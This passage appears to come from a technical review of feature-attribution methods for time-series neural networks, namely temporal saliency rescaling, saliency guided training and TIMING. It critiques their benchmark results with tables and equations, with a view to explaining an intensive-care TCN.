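| TIMING | The explanation | No | No |

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since attribution methods found the right time steps but not the right variables, Ismail and colleagues decided to score the two separately. Their procedure works on top of any attribution method $R$:

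1. Compute the ordinary attribution map of the input $X$.
2. Set all variables at time step $t$ to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all entries. This sum is the relevance of the time step.
3. If the relevance exceeds a threshold, set the variables at that step to zero one at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way.
4. Multiply the two sums. Entries at steps below the threshold get a score of zero.

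With $X_{\setminus t}$ for the input without step $t$ and $X_{\setminus(i,t)}$ for the input without variable $i$ at that step, the score of an entry at a step above the threshold is

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t}=\sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X_{\setminus t})\big|\;\times\;\sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X_{\setminus(i,t)})\big|$$

The multiplication doesn't fully separate time from variables. Suppose one time step has a relevance of 10 and another has 2. A useless variable with a score of 1 at the first step gets 10, so it ranks above a useful variable with a score of 4 at the second step, which gets 8.

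When $R$ is saliency, the procedure scores an entry by how much masking it changes the gradient. In a ReLU network, masking can change the gradient by switching ReLUs on or off, for example. But a linear model has the same gradient for every input, so every entry scores zero, however much it matters. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because, on a linear model with a reference input of zero, masking an entry changes the map by exactly the size of that entry's integrated gradients score.

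The main results compare rescaled saliency with three ordinary methods on the TCN. The combined area is the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy is the average after masking, so lower is better.

| | Saliency | SmoothGrad | DeepLIFT-SHAP | Saliency with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box: combined area | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.344 | 0.399 |
| Middle box: precision | 0.328 | 0.300 | 0.344 | 0.381 |
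| Middle box: accuracy | 64.90 | 64.00 | 68.30 | 62.20 |
| Moving box: combined area | 0.225 | 0.241 | 0.288 | 0.335 |
| Moving box: precision | 0.229 | 0.247 | 0.288 | 0.326 |
| Moving box: accuracy | 95.35 | 92.90 | 94.05 | 84.00 |

Rescaling helps most on the moving box, where it raises the combined area by about half. Accuracy fell there even though multiplying two scores probably concentrates the total in fewer entries, which would make the test mask fewer of them at each level. This is good evidence that the new ranking contains entries the network needed.

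It is less clear whether the rescaled ranking beats chance. On the large boxes, chance gives a precision area of 0.36 or 0.288, depending on which masking levels the area covers. Rescaled saliency exceeds both values on the middle box but only 0.288 on the moving box.

The gain is also small compared with the variation between experiments. On the TCNs that the group trained in 2021, plain saliency beat the random ranking by 0.127 on the middle box and 0.122 on the moving one. Adding either margin to 0.288 gives a precision area of about 0.41, higher than rescaling achieved in 2020. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different kinds of noise.

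Rescaling also improved the maps of digits reshaped into series with 2 or 28 variables, and some looked better than the maps from an image network. Ismail and colleagues again judged the maps by eye.

### Why rescaling fails with SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad was the exception to the general improvement. Ismail and colleagues suspect that its random noise makes it a poor starting point, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose every score has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. Even if masking changes nothing, two maps then differ by $1.13s$ per entry on average, or about $2{,}800s$ over 2,500 entries. This adds roughly the same amount to every time step's score, which can obscure the real differences between steps.

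GradientSHAP also uses random draws, and the extended results list it as a second exception. Using the same draws for both maps should remove most of the error. Without that change, rescaling is poorly suited to SmoothGrad, which had the largest AUPRC gap of the six gradient-based methods on the intensive-care TCN.

### The cost for a 24-hour record

With $T$ time steps and $N$ variables, the full version needs about $T+T(1-\alpha)N$ maps, where $\alpha$ is the share of steps below the threshold. A faster version needs $T+N$ maps because it sets each variable to zero at all time steps at once, then multiplies the result by the relevance of each step.

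| Version, for 24 steps and 164 variables | Maps per patient |
|---|---|
| Full, all hours above the threshold | 3,960 |
| Full, a quarter of the hours above the threshold | 1,008 |
| Cheap | 188 |

ROAR needs scores for about 34,400 training and test patients, which requires 136 million maps for the full version and 6.5 million for the reduced one. If each map comes from integrated gradients with 50 points, both figures are 50 times higher.

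The full version therefore needs about as many passes through the network as ablation, which takes one for each of the 3,936 entries. Ablation ranks the TCN's inputs far better than any gradient-based method, so the full version would be worth the computation only if it ranked them better than ablation does.

The version that needs less computation may suit hospital records well. Masking a patient's age at all 24 hours removes every copy, so the model can't recover the age from another hour. The copies then share one variable score and differ only in the relevance of their hour, so they should rank closer together. The drawback is that the variables rank in the same order at every hour, even if blood pressure matters only at the start and lactate only at the end.

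### Rescaling in a transplant-risk model

In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues (2026) combined temporal saliency rescaling with integrated gradients. Their network uses 22 laboratory values and five other features from the previous 14 days to predict whether a patient will die within seven days. It is a convolutional network called XCM, not a TCN, and they trained it on 891 patients.

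They tested the explanations for plausibility but not faithfulness. A physician with more than 30 years of experience reviewed 20 patients and found the highlighted values generally reasonable. The scores often emphasized urea and total protein, while the physician paid more attention to white blood cells and platelets. Without a removal test or a random ranking, we cannot tell whether the network used different evidence from the physician or the scores were wrong.

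The choice of mask could matter because Rucks and colleagues did not rescale the laboratory values. If they masked with zeros, as the original algorithm does, they replaced normal readings with impossible ones. For example, total protein averages 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so a zero is almost seven standard deviations below the mean and could inflate total protein's score. However, sodium is even further from zero and is not among the six most important laboratory values they discuss, so the effect can't be very general.

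*WinTSR* (2024) presents a later version of the method, which works with windows of time steps, and tests it on five forecasting networks, including a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer, but not a TCN.

### Saliency guided training

In 2021 Ismail and colleagues changed the training instead. For every batch of examples, their procedure computes the gradient with respect to the input, selects the $k$ entries with the lowest values, and replaces them with random values from each variable's range. This produces a masked input $\tilde X$. The network then minimizes

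$$\mathcal L\big(f(X),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big),\qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P_c\ln\frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for the true class $y$. The second penalizes changes in the network's class probabilities when low-gradient entries are replaced. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original input and 0.6 on the masked one, the classification loss is 0.105 and the penalty is 0.226. Ismail and colleagues weighted both terms equally, with $\lambda=1$.

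The penalty treats entries with low gradients as irrelevant. If the network needs one of them, masking it changes the output, and training pushes the network to rely on it less. The procedure may therefore make the network and its gradient map match better by changing which entries the network uses. This is reasonable for a new model, but it can't show which entries an existing TCN was using.

The next table gives the difference in precision from a random ranking after guided training, averaged over the ten synthetic designs. The change from ordinary training is in brackets.

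| | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | GradientSHAP | DeepLIFT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 0.168 (+0.062) | 0.155 (+0.067) | 0.291 (+0.058) | 0.270 (+0.022) | 0.288 (+0.053) | 0.280 (+0.017) |
| LSTM | −0.119 (−0.006) | −0.097 (+0.013) | −0.024 (+0.059) | −0.108 (−0.011) | −0.069 (+0.019) | −0.109 (−0.011) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.118 (+0.058) | 0.084 (+0.044) | 0.245 (+0.057) | 0.263 (+0.061) | 0.250 (+0.052) | 0.272 (+0.058) |
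| Transformer | −0.062 (−0.008) | −0.046 (−0.028) | 0.044 (−0.017) | −0.032 (+0.008) | 0.023 (−0.046) | −0.055 (−0.041) |

Guided training improves all six methods on the TCN, but they already beat the random ranking without it, so the experiment doesn't show that guided training can help on a TCN where gradient-based rankings do no better than random.

The rare-feature design most closely resembles the suspected problem in intensive care, because only 6 of its 50 variables carry the signal and finding the right time steps alone achieves little. Assuming the areas cover masking levels from 10 to 90 percent, guided training raised the TCN's average precision from 40 to 66 percent with integrated gradients and from 17 to 40 percent with saliency. The gradients must therefore have become much better at distinguishing the variables that carry the signal from the rest.

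That success did not carry over to every design. When the rare features moved between examples, precision stayed near chance with saliency and rose only from about 24 to 26 percent with integrated gradients. On the positional-time design, where the class depends on when the signal occurs, all six methods got worse. The gap for DeepLIFT-SHAP fell from 0.237 to 0.035, although the TCN still classified every test example correctly.

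The share of entries to mask could also be difficult to choose for hospital data. Ismail and colleagues say it depends on how much of the input is irrelevant, which nobody knows for a patient record. They did know this for their own boxes, where the share for the TCN ranged from 5 to 80 percent across the designs.

### Were Transformers the hardest to explain?

Ismail and colleagues write that Transformers "have the worst interpretability" in this benchmark, but the paper's averages don't support this. The LSTM has lower precision than the Transformer with all six methods, after both ordinary and guided training. Its recall is also lower with all six methods after ordinary training, and with five after guided training.

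The Transformer benefited least from the new training. Precision fell for five of the six methods. Average recall fell for four methods and rose by no more than 0.002 for the other two, although Ismail and colleagues report that recall improved.

With guided training, the LSTM lost its bias toward late time steps in the tests with early, intermediate and late boxes. Its rankings were still often worse than random on the ten main designs. On the fixed middle box, the gap for integrated gradients shrank from −0.261 to −0.036, while the gap for saliency stayed at −0.280.

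Guided training roughly doubles the memory needed and takes longer. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it increased training time from about 47 to 155 minutes and slightly reduced accuracy, from 92.0 to 91.5 percent. Fine-tuning an existing network takes less computation. On handwritten digits, it achieved 71 percent of full guided training's improvement in the removal test. A hospital could try fine-tuning its TCN this way, but it would still have to treat the result as a new model.

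### TIMING

Ordinary integrated gradients scales the whole series up from the reference input at the same time. Jang and colleagues object that this keeps the relations between time steps intact, so it does not show what happens when they break down. They add that the scaled-down series may look like nothing in the training data. TIMING therefore holds some segments of the series at their real values while it scales the rest up from zero:

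$$R_i=\mathbb E_M\left[x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_i=1\right]$$

The mask $M$ is 0 for entries that TIMING holds fixed and 1 for those it scales. Each segment covers consecutive time steps in one variable. The method averages only over random masks that scale entry $i$.

The function $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$, where ordinary integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ gives both inputs a score of zero, shows what this can add. If $x_2$ stays at 1 while $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, the score of $x_1$ becomes

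$$\int_0^1 2(\alpha-1)\,d\alpha=-1$$

This is the change in output that ablation would measure. In general, TIMING becomes ablation with zeros if it holds every entry except one fixed, and integrated gradients if it holds none fixed.

TIMING also has some of ablation's weaknesses. In the saturating example $f=1-\max(0,1-x_1-x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives each input ½. If TIMING holds the other input fixed at 1 half the time, each score falls to ¼, because the output then stays at 1 and the gradient is zero.

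TIMING sits between the two methods, so it is a promising candidate for the intensive-care TCN, where ablation clearly beat the random ranking and integrated gradients barely did. Jang and colleagues tested TIMING on a GRU, a Transformer and a CNN, but not on a TCN. The three models predicted deaths from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data with 32 variables. The table gives the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) for the top 50 and top 100 entries, where higher is better.

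| | Integrated gradients, 50 entries | TIMING, 50 entries | Integrated gradients, 100 entries | TIMING, 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.342 | 0.366 | 0.469 | 0.505 |
| Transformer | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.129 | 0.140 |
| CNN | 0.925 | 1.173 | 1.349 | 1.826 |

TIMING improves on integrated gradients by 6 to 9 percent on the GRU and the Transformer, and by 27 to 35 percent on the CNN, which is the most similar of the three to a TCN. On the GRU and the Transformer, the gains are about as large as the standard errors over five repetitions. The evidence is stronger for the CNN, where the gains are two to three times the combined standard error.

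The experiments include 13 competing methods but no random ranking, so they don't show how far any method is above chance. CPD values also aren't comparable across networks, because a network with more volatile outputs gets a higher CPD from any ordering of the features.

In the synthetic Switch-Feature dataset, exactly one of three variables is informative at each time step, so about a third of a random ranking's top entries would be informative. On the GRU, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.918 and TIMING 0.926, so TIMING added almost nothing. Both methods must have found the right variables, because choosing time steps alone doesn't improve precision on these data. A GRU with three variables is a much easier case than a TCN with 164.

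Further experiments on the GRU suggest where the gain comes from:

- Holding random single entries instead of segments raised CPD from 0.342 to at most 0.354, about half of TIMING's improvement.
- With only 10 segments of at most 10 hours, which leave most of the record free, CPD was 0.345, hardly better than with integrated gradients.
- When the test replaced removed entries with averages instead of zeros, TIMING's lead shrank to 0.177 against 0.172. TIMING measures change from zero, so a test that removes entries by setting them to zero probably favours it.

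The benefit also varies between datasets. CPD more than doubled on simulated boiler sensor data, from 0.752 to 1.578, but rose only from 0.405 to 0.409 on data about the power use of two freezers.

TIMING takes only about 0.04 seconds per patient because it draws one new mask for each point on the line instead of repeating the whole calculation for every mask. Its default segments are 10 to 48 steps long, so a 24-hour record would need different settings. Its scores no longer add up to the change in output.

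### Repairs from 2026

The newer work still does not test explanations of a TCN's predictions. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses a TCN to produce explanations, but the networks it explains are of other kinds. It learns a dictionary of recurring patterns and explains predictions in terms of these patterns instead of single entries.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training, which trains the network against small, harmful input changes, with a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps. On images, adversarial training made saliency maps sparser but sometimes less stable, and the smoothing restored much of the stability. A TCN could use a similar filter over time, but that alone would not separate the variables.

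Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, build the explanation into the model. Their forecaster first removes each variable's average level, scale and regular cycle. A small network then selects pieces of what remains, and the forecast uses only those. The model needed 14 to 20 percent of the observations to forecast accurately, and its selections were more faithful than those of gradient-based methods.

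This guarantee is incomplete because the selecting network reads the whole series, so an observation it leaves out can still influence the forecast by changing which others it picks. Excluded observations also contribute to the average level and scale. The design replaces the original model completely, and a simple feed-forward network makes the forecast, so its results provide little evidence about how to explain a TCN.
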